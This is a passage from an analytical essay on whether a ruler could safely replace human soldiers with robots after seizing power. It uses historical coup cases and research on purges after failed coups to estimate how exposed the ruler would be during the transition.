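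Attempts to change who serves in the armed forces are the closest precedent for replacing soldiers with machines. When Daniel arap Moi succeeded Jomo Kenyatta as president of Kenya, he began to dismantle the ethnically stacked army he had inherited, starting with the high command. Luo and Kikuyu junior officers responded by seizing Nairobi airport and the Voice of Kenya radio station, but loyal army units put down the revolt (Harkness, *When Soldiers Rebel*). On April 6, 1984, members of Cameroon's Republican Guard rebelled over cuts to their numbers and also failed.

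Kenya and Cameroon show that soldiers may rebel over losing their jobs even when their chances are poor. In both countries, the rebels lost to human units that would still fight for the president. A ruler who planned to replace every unit could not be sure that any would fight the rebels.

A ruler who leaves the army alone and adds a machine guard beside it could also provoke a coup attempt, probably an early one. De Bruin found that coup attempts become more likely in the year after a ruler creates a new security force, though she studied human forces.

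### When a counter-coup fails

Premise 5 sets a stricter condition than the ruler needs to meet, because a ruler can survive a counter-coup attempt and finish the replacement afterwards. A failed attempt may even make the replacement easier.

In *The Rush To Personalize*, Timoneda, Escribà-Folch and Chin studied what dictators did after 139 failed coups between 1946 and 2010. They measured personalism, the degree to which a ruler controls a regime alone, on a scale from 0 to 1. The score reflects factors such as whether the ruler personally controls the security forces, promotes officers for loyalty and has created his own armed unit. The score rose by an average of 0.06 in years when the ruler survived a coup attempt, compared with 0.009 in other years.

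The jump also appears in models that compare the same ruler before and after the attempt. It is clearest within three years and statistically much weaker over the longer term. Timoneda and colleagues found no similar jump after failed assassinations or the start of civil wars, so it does not seem to be a general response to danger. They argue that the ruler learns from a failed coup which insiders are disloyal, and that the others become less willing to try again.

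Muammar Gaddafi of Libya is their main example. He took power in 1969 with a council of 12 officers, and by 1974 his influence seemed to be shrinking. In 1975 some members of the council and other officers attempted a coup. After it failed, Gaddafi cut the council to five members, abolished it two years later, and began to put members of his tribe and then his family into sensitive military posts. He might have used reliable robots instead of tribesmen and relatives if he had had them.

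*Leader survival and purges after a failed coup d'état* (Easton and Siverson, 2018) found that authoritarian leaders who purged more severely after a failed coup stayed in power longer, while democratic leaders who did so did not. This does not prove that the purges protected the authoritarian leaders, since a ruler who is already strong can purge more harshly. Paul Biya of Cameroon ruled for decades after the Republican Guard revolted in 1984. He disbanded the guard, and most of the rebels faced execution or long prison terms.

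A ruler with machines could use a failed counter-coup in the same way. It would give him a public reason to disarm the army and remove some of the people best able to stop him. Officers who understood this would fear that a badly planned attempt could get them all dismissed, and some might betray the plotters to prevent it.

But part of the explanation for the Libyan case would not apply to a ruler who is about to replace insiders with machines. Timoneda and colleagues argue that insiders who stayed out of the coup accept the ruler's new powers because those powers also protect their own positions. If they are going to lose those positions anyway, they have little reason to help. All of these rulers had also first survived a coup attempt, and about half of attempts succeed.

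### How long the ruler is exposed

The length of the transition depends on how many machines the ruler needs and how quickly factories can supply them. Suppose he needs 10,000 and receives 500 a month. Replacement then takes 20 months. If his risk of overthrow is about 2.5% a year, the highest that Sudduth's model predicts for an otherwise typical dictator, he has a 4% chance of being overthrown before all the machines are in place. Two of the nine juntas that took power between 2020 and 2023 fell to another coup within a year. At that rate, 22% a year, the chance would be about 34%.

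If factories delivered 2,000 machines a month, replacement would take five months, and the two figures would fall to about 1% and 10%. The risk of a counter-coup would then depend as much on production as on politics. A ruler who had to import the machines might wait longer, or lose the supply if other governments objected to the coup.

Neither rate comes from rulers who were trying to replace their whole army, and trying to do so could raise the risk. But the risk should fall as machines arrive, so the ruler does not have to wait for all of them. In the example with a prize of 0.8 for success and a loss of 0.4 for failure, he needs only enough machines to keep the officers' chance of success below one third. A few hundred robots around the capital might be enough, long before the other thousands were ready, if officers believed the robots worked.

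The early protection Sudduth found for coup-installed rulers would also help, but it is statistically clear for only about three years. A 20-month programme would fit within that period. A programme that had to wait five years for robots that could make arrests would outlast it, and the ruler would spend the later years relying on officers who had recovered their strength and knew the robots were coming.
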